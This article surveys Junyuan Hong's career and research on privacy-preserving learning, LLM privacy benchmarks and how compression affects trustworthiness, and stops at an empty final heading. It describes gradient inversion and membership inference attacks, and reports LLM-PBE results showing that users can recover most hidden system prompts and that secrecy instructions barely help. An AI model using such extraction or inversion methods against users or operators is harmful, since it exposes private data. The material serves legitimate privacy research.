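# Junyuan Hong: career and research, from data privacy to trustworthy language models

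## Career, collaborators and idea of trustworthy AI

Junyuan "Jason" Hong is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He researches trustworthy machine learning, which aims to build AI systems that protect personal data, treat groups of people fairly and keep working safely when attacked. In his doctoral research, finished in 2023, he developed ways for computers to learn from private records without exposing them. Since then he has worked mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2024 he and two large teams published benchmarks that measure how these models leak private data and how their behaviour changes when engineers compress them. In 2025 he and other colleagues studied whether junk web text gives a model a kind of "brain rot". He also works on chatbots for older people at risk of dementia.

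### Models, training and fine-tuning

A model, in this field, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It computes an output from an input such as a scan or a sentence. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The usual method, gradient descent, makes them useful by repeating a small step many times. In each step, a program runs some examples through the model and computes the loss, a number that is larger when the outputs are worse. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of its slopes, one for each weight) and η is the size of the step.

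A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units. Developers train it in this way on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. After "the nurse took the patient's blood", for instance, it should give "pressure" a high probability. Developers then usually tune the model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as one hospital's notes. It uses the same procedure but needs far less data, because the model's weights already hold a good deal of general knowledge.

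The recurring privacy problem in Hong's work comes from the way models train. Each training step depends on the examples in it, so each record can leave a trace in the weights. Most traces are too faint to matter, but a model can memorise an unusual string, such as a telephone number, and a user can sometimes extract it later. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because the datasets are small and often confidential.

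In Hong's papers, trustworthiness is a group of properties that researchers measure separately, including privacy, fairness, robustness (steady performance on unusual or deliberately corrupted inputs), ethics and low toxicity.

### From physics to Singapore

According to his website, Hong received a bachelor's degree in physics, with a minor in computer science, from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2015, and a master's in computer science there in 2018. His early papers had no evident connection with privacy. His entry in the bibliography database dblp begins with a 2016 paper on classifying sequences of data and continues with work on recognising human actions. Huanhuan Chen co-authored all of these papers.

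Hong earned his doctorate in computer science and engineering at Michigan State University under Jiayu Zhou. Zhou's expertise covered machine learning, data mining and biomedical informatics, according to a news item on the university's *Jiayu Zhou* page, and Hong continued to draw on these fields. His dissertation, *Data-Centric Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Hong, 2023), was about protecting people whose data a model learns from. His examining committee consisted of Zhou, Anil Jain, Sijia Liu and Zhangyang (Atlas) Wang, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin).

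Hong next became a postdoctoral fellow at UT Austin under Wang, with whom he had already worked for years as part of a collaboration between two laboratories. In September 2020 Hong gave a seminar to Wang's group in Austin on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change an algorithm's output. Their first joint papers appeared in 2021. By the end of 2023 they had published eight together, all with Zhou as a co-author. Haotao Wang, a doctoral student in Zhangyang Wang's group, co-authored six of them.

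Hong's fellowship in Austin probably ran from 2023 to 2025. His website doesn't give the months, but he mentored doctoral students there during those years, and the university still listed him as a member in December 2024. He then went to Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School in Boston. NUS describes that period as training, which suggests another fellowship rather than a permanent staff post.

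Hong moved to Singapore around the middle of 2026. In an undated recruiting notice for his new group, the CoSTA@NUS Lab, he wrote that he was still working in Boston, and in the Chinese version he gave autumn 2026 as the start of his post at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He was still described as "incoming" on his website in June 2026. By July the university had listed him as an assistant professor on its staff page, *Hong Junyuan*. If he left Austin in 2025, he spent at most about a year and a half in Boston.

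### The Austin groups

In Texas, Hong worked most closely with VITA (Visual Informatics at Texas, Austin), Wang's research group. The group studies much more than images. In 2024, it announced papers on three-dimensional scene reconstruction, medical imaging, more efficient training of language models, and pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. Wang also co-founded a conference on such sparse models. Hong brought questions about privacy and fairness to a group with long experience of making models smaller, which probably explains why one of their main joint projects studied how compression affects trustworthiness.

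Wang was not in Austin full-time for much of the fellowship. According to Texas ECE's *Atlas Wang* profile, he has been on leave since May 2024 to serve as research director of XTX Markets, a trading firm in New York. He remained Hong's official host, and the two continued to publish together.

The fellowship was part of the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML). The US National Science Foundation chose UT Austin to lead the institute in 2020, as one of the first seven in a national programme of AI research institutes. Adam Klivans, a computer scientist, directs it, and its partners include the University of Washington, Wichita State University and Microsoft Research. AI Institutes' *IFML* profile describes its aim as developing new basic algorithms, including ones that can recover when an adversary tampers with a dataset. In July 2025, the university announced in UT Austin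 News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability* (2025) that the foundation would continue funding the institute.

Hong had looser ties to two other Austin programmes. One, Good Systems, is a university-wide effort on the ethics of AI that brings together people from 34 disciplines, including the social sciences and humanities. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* defines a good system as "a socially beneficial human-AI partnership" guided by values such as equity, transparency and justice. Hong presented joint work on image generators at the Good Systems symposium in March 2024, which found that fine-tuning can increase the risk of leaking private training data.

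The other was the UT AI Health Lab, which Ying Ding of the School of Information leads with the engineer Jon Tamir. The lab's *About Us* page now lists Hong among its alumni. In December 2024, Hong, Ding and three researchers from other universities organised a workshop on generative AI in health at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The premise of the lab's *GenAI for Health* (2024) was that the public does not yet trust generative AI with its health, partly because the systems have weaknesses and partly because they do not adequately comply with health policy. The organisers therefore invited policy specialists as well as engineers and clinicians.

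### Who worked with him on what

Hong's publications divide fairly cleanly by supervisor. Zhou co-authored all fifteen conference and journal items that dblp lists for Hong from 2021 to 2023. Many of them concern privacy or federated learning, in which devices or institutions keep their data and share only updates to a model. Wang became Hong's most frequent senior co-author in 2024. He co-authored all four papers on language models that Hong published in conference proceedings or journals that year, while Zhou's papers with Hong mainly continued older themes.

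Hong's interest in medicine also dates from his time at Michigan. *AI for Dementia Healthcare* (Hong, 2018), a project page he has continued to update, lists studies with Zhou and the dementia researcher Hiroko Dodge on detecting mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that can precede dementia. Wang later joined them to work on a chatbot. Hong had therefore worked in this area for several years before he moved to a hospital in Boston.

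Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who also works with the company Virtue AI, is Hong's most frequent outside collaborator on trust. Li and Hong co-wrote five papers from 2023 and 2024. These include one on a method for writing prompts without revealing the private examples they are based on, the study of image generators that Hong presented at Good Systems, and one on a software agent that checks the actions of other AI agents. Li also co-wrote both 2024 benchmarks.

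Hong's co-authors on those benchmarks include two better-known researchers: Dawn Song, who works on computer security at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The compression benchmark has fifteen authors and the privacy benchmark thirteen, and people join such teams to contribute models, tests or computing expertise. Sharing a paper on measured leaks and biases is therefore no evidence that they agree about catastrophic risk. In his own summary of his research aims, Hong discusses privacy, efficiency, ethical norms and healthcare, and takes no position on whether people might lose control of advanced AI.

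Hong is the first author of the compression study, and in this field the first author is usually the person who did the most work. Qinbin Li is the first author of the privacy benchmark, *LLM-PBE*, and Hong is the second.

Hong received two main recognitions in 2024, one of them for the privacy benchmark. In August, the International Conference on Very Large Databases (VLDB), a leading meeting on data management, made the paper a finalist for its best-paper award. NUS was among the co-authors' institutions (Texas ECE, *Junyuan Hong Named Best Paper Award Finalist at VLDB2024*, 2024), two years before Hong took up his own post there. The other recognition came from MLCommons (2024), a consortium best known for benchmarks of AI hardware and software, which selected him from more than 170 applicants as one of 41 "Rising Stars", a programme for promising early-career researchers.

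Hong also lists coverage by Nature News, WIRED, Forbes, Fortune and the White House. The White House link in his recruiting notice leads to a government announcement of the winners of a privacy-technology competition in March 2023.

### Trust as several things at once

Hong's central claim about trustworthy AI is that it has many parts, and that improving one in isolation can damage the others. His example is privacy, where he writes that "overzealous" protection can reduce transparency, robustness or fairness.

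He states this in a sentence without explaining the mechanisms, but they are not hard to reconstruct, starting with fairness. A common way to protect individuals is to add random noise to a calculation, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a given person's record was in it. Suppose a hospital publishes the average test score of two groups of patients, and adds to each group's total a random number that is typically about 100 in size. The noise shifts the average by about 0.01 in a group of 10,000 patients and by about 1, a hundred times as much, in a group of 100. A model that learns from noisy updates can serve minorities worse for a similar reason.

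Robustness can suffer for a different reason. The people who coordinate the training cannot inspect data that never leave the hospitals or phones that hold them, so they may not notice that a participant has mislabelled its records or altered them to corrupt the model. Privacy conflicts more directly with transparency, because an auditor who is not allowed to see the training data will struggle to find out why a model treats some applicants or patients badly.

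Hong says that making a model more private can worsen other properties, such as fairness, but not that it must. Much of his own research would make little sense if it always did. He describes a 2021 method for federated learning as a way to obtain both privacy and fairness, and a later method for writing prompts as a way to combine privacy with efficiency. His claim is better understood as a warning that a developer who reports that a model has become more private has not shown that it is more trustworthy, because the same change may have made it less fair in a way that nobody measured. Read this way, the claim can be tested, and it gives a reason to build benchmarks that score many properties side by side.

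Scoring each property separately leaves open how much fairness to give up for a certain amount of privacy, and a hospital and an advertising company could reasonably choose differently. The list of properties also varies. Hong's 2024 MLCommons profile lists privacy, robustness, security and ethics, while the NUS staff page lists privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. The first list doesn't name fairness, so a system could do well on it and still treat one group of users much worse than another.

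Hong describes trust as a reflection of social norms and values, which implies that engineers cannot settle the balance by themselves. This view is also part of his case for working on dementia. He treats medical projects as testbeds for applying general principles to particular demands: a patient's right to decide, the confidentiality of a conversation, and access for people who could not otherwise afford the technology.

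## Doctoral research at Michigan State: learning from private data

Hong organised his dissertation, *Data-Centric Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, by where the data are kept while a model trains. One organisation may hold all the records, the owners may keep their records and do the training themselves, or a cloud company may train the model on public data that resemble the private records. In each case, people have to trust a different party and give up something different for privacy. The experiments mostly use small image classifiers, which are much simpler than the language models Hong studied later.

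### Central data and the privacy budget

If a hospital collects its patients' records and trains a model on them, the patients have to trust the hospital to store the records safely. No algorithm can guarantee that it will. An algorithm can, however, limit what the finished model reveals to outsiders. Differential privacy does this by comparing pairs of datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

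P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less an outsider can infer about whether a particular person's record was in the data. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound set by ε fails. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 4, it can make the outcome up to about 55 times as likely.

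Noisy gradient descent applies this definition to training. In each step the program calculates a separate gradient for every record and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit G to length G. A single record can then change the average of N gradients by at most about G/N. The program adds random noise in proportion to that amount and updates the weights with the result:

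w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (g(t) + σ(t) · G · ν / N).

Here g(t) is the average clipped gradient in step t, σ(t) is the noise level, and ν is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Because the noise is divided by N, it does more damage in small datasets, and medical studies often have fewer than 1,000 participants.

Every step uses up part of the privacy budget. In the accounting system Hong used, a step uses 1/σ², and all the steps together may use no more than a total R, which one can convert into ε and δ. The simplest schedule gives every step the same share. Other researchers had already found in experiments that it works better to reduce the noise as training goes on. In *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* (2021), Hong, Wang and Zhou gave a theory of why this helps and derived a schedule from it.

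Noise in an early step does less harm because later steps pull the weights back towards a good solution, while nothing corrects the noise in the last step. Suppose each step multiplies the remaining error by γ, a number below 1. The noise in step t of T then adds to the final error in proportion to γ^(T−t) · σ(t)². With two steps, a γ of 1/4 and the budget R split equally, both steps have σ² = 2/R, and the error from noise is proportional to 0.5/R + 2/R = 2.5/R. If the first step gets a third of the budget and the second gets two thirds, σ² is 3/R in the first and 1.5/R in the second, and the total falls to 0.75/R + 1.5/R = 2.25/R. The error from noise is a tenth lower for the same privacy guarantee.

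The advantage grows with the number of steps. For a model with D weights, the team's upper bound on the extra loss is proportional to D · ln N / (N²R) with equal shares and to D / (N²R) with the best schedule. The bounds differ by a factor of ln N, which is about 7 for 1,000 records and 14 for a million. The difference in practice may not be as large, because these are worst-case bounds that leave out constants and assume a shape for the loss function that a neural network's may not have. The advantage is also smaller with momentum, a common variant of gradient descent that averages each gradient with earlier ones, because the averaging already evens out the influence of the steps.

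The team tested a neural network on small sets of handwritten 3s and 5s, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸. As the number of images grew, the uneven schedule gave lower training loss and higher test accuracy than the even one. The researchers chose the number of training steps by trying many values, and didn't count that search against the privacy budget. Earlier studies had done the same, but leaving it out makes the reported guarantee somewhat stronger than the one a real user would get.

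Noisy gradient descent is still the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. Hong seems to have stopped working on budget schedules, although he later used differential privacy for language-model prompts. *Privacy in Collaborative ML* (Hong, 2018), a list of papers that he kept updating, includes no later work on budget schedules.

### Data that stay with their owners

Federated learning does away with the central store. A server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it for a while on its own records, and the clients send back their new weights. The server then averages them, giving clients with more records more influence:

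w = Σ (n_k / N) · w_k,

where n_k is the number of records that client k holds, w_k is the value it returns, and N is the total number of records. Suppose a client with 100 records returns 0.2 for some weight and a client with 300 records returns 0.6. The new value is (100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0.6 = 0.5. The server sends out the averaged model and the cycle begins again.

Clients no longer have to trust anyone with their raw records, but they have to provide computing power and send models back and forth. Keeping data local doesn't guarantee privacy, because each client calculates its update from its records, and the update can reveal them. Suppose a simple model predicts w·x + b for a record x whose correct answer is y, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for w is (w·x + b − y) · x, and the gradient for b is (w·x + b − y). Unless the error is zero, anyone who sees both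 gradients can divide the first by the second and recover x, which is the entire record.

Larger networks and batches of records make this harder, but attackers can still search for an approximate answer. They start with made-up data and adjust it until its gradient points in the same direction as the client's. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (Zhang, Drew and colleagues, 2023), which Hong co-wrote, calls this gradient inversion and describes two related attacks. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, and in attribute inference, the attacker fills in missing details of a partly known record. A client must therefore either trust the server not to try these attacks or protect its updates with encryption or noise. Hong kept working on the problem, and in 2023 he and others proposed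 a less computationally intensive way to estimate how much a gradient reveals.

#### Narrowing gaps between groups

The averaging formula can also disadvantage groups with fewer records. If most records come from men, for example, the shared model will mainly fit men. The usual remedies require a central server to know who belongs to which group, information that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

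In *Federated Adversarial Debiasing for Fair and Transferable Representations*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proposed FADE, a method that leaves the group label on the client's device. In each client's model, an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the answer from that list, and a discriminator predicts the client's group from the same list. Training makes the discriminator as accurate as possible while adjusting the encoder so that the classifier does well and the discriminator does badly. If this works, the encoded data of the two groups look alike, and the classifier has little basis for treating them differently. Clients can decline to train the discriminator and still take part in everything else.

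A phone usually belongs to one person, so the discriminator on it trains on data from a single group. It becomes useful only after the server averages discriminators from both groups. If one group rarely takes part, the averaged discriminator is almost insensitive to it. The team therefore squared the discriminator's loss, which gives more weight to the large losses of the group that takes part less often.

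The main experiment was about types of photograph, not social groups. One client had labelled images of office objects from one source, such as an online shop. Three others had unlabelled images from a different source, such as a webcam, and each had only some of the kinds of object. Averaged over nine such pairs of sources, the best version of FADE classified 80.7% of the unlabelled images correctly, compared with 76.8% for the best competing method and 72.2% for a model trained only on the labelled source, with no adaptation. But when the three clients had the same mix of objects, the competing method was more accurate, at 83.6% to FADE's 81.7%. A simpler version of FADE failed to converge on some pairs and averaged 70.3%, less than the model with no adaptation.

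The evidence on fairness between people is more limited. In one test, the team used data on daily activities, such as walking speed, to detect mild cognitive impairment in 20 women and 6 men. They measured unfairness as the sum of the differences between the sexes in false-positive and false-negative rates. Without a discriminator, this sum was above 0.2. The squared loss reduced it in every setting, while the ordinary loss failed to do so in most. With only six men, though, one unusual patient could change the result considerably.

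FADE also creates a privacy risk. Because it makes data from different clients look alike, a malicious client could use the discriminator to imitate a victim's data and so reconstruct it. Hong and colleagues concluded from their theorem that such an attack is possible in general. They suggested that clients add noise or opt out more often, but according to their analysis, opting out also weakens the correction for bias. This is an example of the conflict between privacy and fairness that Hong later made central to his research plans. FADE attracted some early notice in medicine, where the survey *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) presented it as an example of fair learning without shared data.

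#### Fitting the model to the device

Clients differ in hardware as well as in data. A workstation may be able to train a large network that a cheap phone can't hold in memory. In one earlier solution, each device trained as wide a slice of the network as it could manage, where width means the number of units in each layer. But only the powerful devices trained the full network, so it never learned from the other devices' data.

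*Efficient Split-Mix Federated Learning for On-Demand and In-Situ Customization* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the wide network with several narrow ones, such as eight that are each an eighth as wide. In each round, a powerful client trains all eight, while a weak client trains one and then a different one the next time, so every narrow network is eventually trained on every client's data. After training, a device runs as many as it has room for at that moment and averages their predictions.

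The team tested this on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles that range from photographs to quick sketches, divided among 30 clients. Four equal groups of clients could train networks at full, half, quarter and one-eighth width, respectively. Split-Mix classified 68.4% of test images correctly with one narrow network and 74.2% with all eight. The accuracy of an improved version of the earlier method fell from 66.9% at the smallest width to 58.7% at full width. At full width, Split-Mix needed 7.2 million weights, while the earlier method needed 57.1 million. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so a network an eighth as wide has about a 64th of the weights, and eight of them together have about an eighth.

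Results on CIFAR-10, another set of images, were closer, at 52.7% against 49.9% for full width. An ordinary wide network reached 53.3% when the team ignored the limits on the clients' hardware, so narrow networks do lose some accuracy. Split-Mix lets more devices take part in federated learning, which matters for fairness if poorer people own the weaker phones, but it adds no privacy protection. The approach is harder to apply to today's language models because even an eighth-width version of a model with 70 billion weights would have roughly a billion, which is a lot for a phone to train.

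### Outsourced training without uploaded data

Some devices cannot train even a narrow network. During an internship at Sony AI, Hong worked on a way for a cloud server to do the training for them without receiving their data. In *Outsourcing Training without Uploading Data via Efficient Collaborative Open-Source Sampling*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) assumed that the server already has a large and varied collection of public images, some of which resemble the private images on the device. The problem is to find those public images without showing the server the private ones.

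The server first sorts its public images into clusters of similar ones and sends the client only the centre of each cluster, as a short list of numbers. The client matches each of its private images to the nearest centre, counts the matches and returns the counts. The server then picks more public images from the clusters with high counts, favouring images within a cluster that differ from one another. After someone labels the selected images, the server trains a model on them for the client, which does no training itself.

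The counts can still reveal private information. If one cluster consists of scans of a rare disease, a count of 1 suggests that the client has a patient with that disease. The client therefore adds random noise to the counts before sending them, which provides differential privacy for each image. The noise is not meant to hide the general make-up of the collection, so a server that receives noisy counts of about 600, 380 and 20 still learns that most of the client's images belong to the first cluster. A company might object to this if the make-up of its data is a trade secret, even though a patient may not.

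The table gives average accuracy in the version where people label the selected images.

| Test | Public images chosen with the client's counts | Public images chosen at random | Client's own data, trained locally | ε of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 1,000 public images | 82.5% | 79.9% | 80.6% | 0.58 |
| DomainNet, 3,000 public images | 86.7% | 85.1% | 80.6% | 0.58 |
| Handwritten and printed digits, 5,000 public images | 86.4% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 0.22 |

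The method beat random choice by about two percentage points but gave up a little privacy, whereas random choice gives up none. How it compares with local training depends on the public data. Outsourcing did better than local training in the DomainNet test, where the server's collection included images in the client's own style, but eight points worse in the digits test, where it included none. The same could happen to a hospital with unusual patients. The client also gives up more privacy if it has to help label the public images, with ε between about 3.5 and 5.4.

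The division of labour has lasted better than this algorithm. Hong used it again in his later work on prompts, where a local device sends a cloud model something less revealing than the data.

### The privacy prize

In 2022 and 2023 the US and British governments ran parallel competitions for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). Zhou's laboratory entered the American one with Steve Drew's group from the University of Calgary. Hong was one of five members of their team, ILLIDAN Lab, and Dong and Zhang wrote the code. The White House (2023) announced on 31 March that the team had placed third in the financial crime track, where seven teams had submitted complete entries. The prize was $25,000, according to Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*.

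The task was to spot suspicious international payments. A messaging network such as Swift, which carries payment instructions between banks, has records of the payments but not the banks' information about the accounts at either end. For example, a payment to a frozen account looks normal without the receiving bank's information. Swift supplied artificial data for the competition, so no real customers were at risk.

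The banks held the same kind of information about different people, as ordinary federated learning assumes, but the messaging network held a different kind of information about the same payments. The team therefore combined two forms of federated learning. Each bank trained an encoder on its account data, and a server averaged the encoders. To check a payment, the messaging network sent the account numbers to the two banks, which encoded the account information and returned it encrypted. The messaging network joined this to its own data, added noise and trained a classifier made of many decision trees.

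Zhang and colleagues scored the system by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It scored 0.684, against 0.704 for a model with all the data in one place, so the loss from privacy was small. But when the team divided the accounts among 50 or more banks, the score without noise fell to 0.534. In a test with 100 banks, averaging the encoders ten times instead of once brought the score back to 0.704, but this required more communication.

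The privacy protection is weakened because the messaging network can group accounts by status without decoding anything. The account information in the test was only a status code from 0 to 11, and a fixed encoder turns each code into the same numbers every time, so the network receives at most twelve different replies. The noise doesn't prevent this grouping, because the network adds it after receiving the replies. The team's paper gives the amount of noise but no ε.

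The organisers had invited "red teams" to attack the entries. NIST, the US standards agency that co-sponsored the competition, reports in *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* that the winning red team targeted the banks' account flags and exposed them with nearly perfect accuracy. Its attacks worked on more than one design. NIST doesn't name the entries that failed, so it is unclear whether ILLIDAN Lab's was among them.

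The problem was still open three years later. *HybridFL* (2026) cites the team's paper and addresses the same kind of divided data. It also has participants share encoded information, and it leaves protecting that information to future work.

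## Research at UT Austin: privacy and compression in language models

At UT Austin, Hong first worked on how someone with private data can use a cloud-based large language model without handing the data over. He had worked on a similar problem at Sony AI, but with a different kind of cloud model.

### Writing prompts from private examples

A good instruction can make a language model much better at a task, and the easiest way to find one is to try many on real examples. A hospital may not be allowed to send its notes to a cloud company for this, and the company won't give the hospital its model. In *DP-OPT*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a small local model write the instruction, so only the instruction goes to the cloud.

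The instruction can still give away the data. When the team used an earlier method without privacy protection, the local model copied three phrases from its film-review examples straight into the prompt. DP-OPT prevents this with a kind of vote:

1. The local model labels the private examples, and the program notes which labels are right.
2. The program splits a random batch of these examples into groups that don't overlap. It shows each group to the local model, which proposes the next word of the instruction.
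3. The program counts the proposals and picks one of the most popular, with some randomness. It then repeats step 2 for the next word, and stops early if the groups can't agree.
4. After writing several instructions, the program tests them on a separate set of private examples and picks one of the best, again with some randomness.

Each record is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote on each word, and the randomness hides a difference that small. Every word uses up part of the privacy budget.

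With a privacy budget of ε = 8, the team sent the prompts to DaVinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Average accuracy on four classification tasks was 81.4%, compared with 76.3% for a plain instruction and 82.9% for a prompt that contained private examples. Most of the gain over the plain instruction came from one task, sorting questions into six types, where accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.7%. Accuracy on the other three tasks changed by less than three points.

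DP-OPT protects only the examples used to create the prompt. If the hospital later asks the cloud model about a new patient, the company still receives that patient's text.

### Measuring what models leak

Private text can enter a language model through its first, general training (pre-training), fine-tuning or a prompt. In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a set of privacy tests covering all three. Their data included about 500,000 Enron emails, 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, code from 22,133 public repositories and more than 6,000 prompts. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several versions of Claude, and models with downloadable weights such as Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and Pythia.

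The main tests measure three things. Extraction accuracy is how often a model correctly completes a private string, such as an email address. A membership score shows how well someone can tell training texts from other texts. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Prompt leakage is the share of hidden prompts that a user can recover almost word for word.

Larger models leaked more. Llama 2 completed 3.54% of the Enron addresses with 7 billion weights and 4.59% with 70 billion. Models in the Pythia family almost never completed made-up addresses in the same format, so they had memorised the real ones rather than just guessing. Prompt leakage rose from 56.7% to 83.0% between the same two sizes of Llama 2. Telling a model to keep its prompt secret made little difference. The best such instruction reduced GPT-4's leakage from 80.7% to 79.3%.

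Newer models seemed to leak less of their training data. Leakage fell across three versions of GPT-3.5 released between March and November 2023, although the improvement slowed. The last version completed 3.39% of the addresses, and Claude 2.1 completed only 0.42%. A low score may mean that a model declines to answer rather than that it has memorised less. Newer models were also better at guessing personal details, such as age or occupation, from what a user writes. Claude 2.1 got 35.4% of these right within three guesses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 87.1%.

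Differential privacy looked very effective for fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on the court cases, Llama 2 7B had membership scores between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on the test, and an extraction accuracy of 24.2%. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the membership scores fell to about 0.5 and extraction accuracy to 3.2%, while the model became only slightly worse at predicting text. Removing names and other identifiers from the data worsened its predictions much more and gave less protection.

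Later work weakened this result. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B at the same ε on texts similar to its pre-training data. An older membership test scored 0.55 on average, but a stronger one scored 0.78. The higher score is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, because an ε of 8 allows scores up to 0.9997. The low scores in 2024 showed that the tests of the time had failed, but a better test could still succeed.

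The 0.78 may be somewhat too high. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee should limit the average score to about 0.525, but Marek and colleagues measured 0.64, possibly because they reported the best result from several settings of the test.

### How quantization and pruning work

Compression reduces the memory or computation a trained model needs. A model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 GB if it stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. That is too much for many consumer graphics cards. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the same model needs about 13 GB at 8 bits and 6.5 GB at 4.

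Storing weights in fewer bits makes them less precise because they have to be rounded. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. Three bits allow only eight values, so the steps are about twice as large and the same weight might become 0.4.

GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, limit the damage using calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model. GPTQ adjusts other weights to make up for each rounding error. AWQ uses the signals inside the model to find the weights that matter most, and rescales them so that rounding changes them less.

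Pruning in the 2:4 pattern sets two weights in every row of four to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, keeps the two largest, ignoring their signs, so the row 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05 becomes 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0. Another method, Wanda, also accounts for how large each weight's input usually is. It would keep −0.1 instead of 0.4 if the input to −0.1 were typically ten times as large as the others. A third, SparseGPT, also adjusts the weights that remain. Some chips can use the regular pattern to skip the zeros and run faster, which is difficult when the zeros are scattered.

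### The compression study

Developers usually check a compressed model's benign performance, meaning how well it does on ordinary knowledge and language tasks. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested whether these checks miss changes in trustworthiness. They used GPTQ, AWQ and the three pruning methods to compress three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. Llama 2 had only pre-training, while the other two had further training for conversation.

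For benign performance they used MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. For trustworthiness they used DecodingTrust, a benchmark from 2023 with eight dimensions:

- stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics
- robustness to deliberately altered text, to unfamiliar kinds of input and to misleading examples in the prompt

All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

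The team first compared models of roughly equal size in memory. Models compressed to 8 bits stayed within 3 points of the originals on every measure, while pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions. Staying close to the original isn't always an advantage, because an 8-bit copy keeps the larger model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Models trained with only 7 billion weights beat their larger counterparts by more than 5 points on three or four dimensions, always including fairness.

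The team then compressed Llama 2 13B Chat further. At 4 bits, the model lost less than 5 points on every dimension, and its ethics score rose sharply. At 3 bits, the two quantization methods gave very different results.

| Llama 2 13B Chat | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics score at 4 bits (originally 54.1) | 76.3 | 62.8 |
| Loss on MMLU at 3 bits | about 8 points | about 3 points |
| Largest loss in trustworthiness at 3 bits | about 50 points (toxicity) | about 10 points (fairness) |
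| Instruction-following score at 3 bits, out of 10 (originally 7.00) | 2.89 | 6.42 |

The ethics test measures whether a model recognises immoral actions. In one part, the description of the action includes an excuse such as "But it was accidental." The 4-bit GPTQ model was much less likely to accept these excuses, but the improvement disappeared at 3 bits. Hong and colleagues suggest that moderate compression may bring out knowledge that the original model has but doesn't use, though they don't show how this would work. The improvements often came where the original model did badly, and Llama 2 13B Chat was weak on ethics before compression. This part of the test also scores only immoral actions, so a model could do better just by calling more actions wrong.

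The toxicity failure has a clearer explanation. The team had told the model not to write anything toxic, but after GPTQ compressed it to 3 bits, it largely stopped following instructions. It responded to about 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, while the versions with more bits responded to 10% to 60%. It also lost about 30 points on unfamiliar inputs, partly because it used the wrong format, writing "neg" or "pos" where the test required "negative" or "positive". Its MMLU score fell by about 8 points, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could easily have missed the other problems.

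### Refusals and calibration data

Refusals can make a model look more trustworthy than it is. In the fairness test, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the score depends on how much its rates of correct and mistaken "yes" answers differ between men and women. A refusal counts as "no". Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 of 100 high-earning men and 60 of 100 high-earning women, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it then refuses to answer half the time for both groups, it identifies 40 men and 30 women, and the gap shrinks to 10 points, so the model is rated fairer even though it is much less useful.

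The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama 2 13B Chat seemed fairer, but it refused more than half the questions. The 4-bit version became fairer without refusing more often than the original model, so its improvement is more credible.

Refusals don't explain the gain in ethics either. Hong and colleagues counted a refusal as recognising an immoral action, which favours models that refuse often, but the 4-bit model did better even though it refused less.

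The choice of calibration data also affects the scores, so two developers who compress the same model with the same method can get noticeably different results. The team repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit experiments with three random samples of calibration text. With GPTQ, the results for fairness, ethics and misleading examples varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits, and some results varied by as much as 15 points at 3 bits. GPTQ's gain of 22 points on ethics is well above the variation at 4 bits, but many smaller differences are not. No sample gave the best result on every dimension, and the team couldn't tell from MMLU scores which compressed models had become less trustworthy. They therefore recommended a full set of trust tests for each heavily compressed model.

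### Later tests of the conclusions

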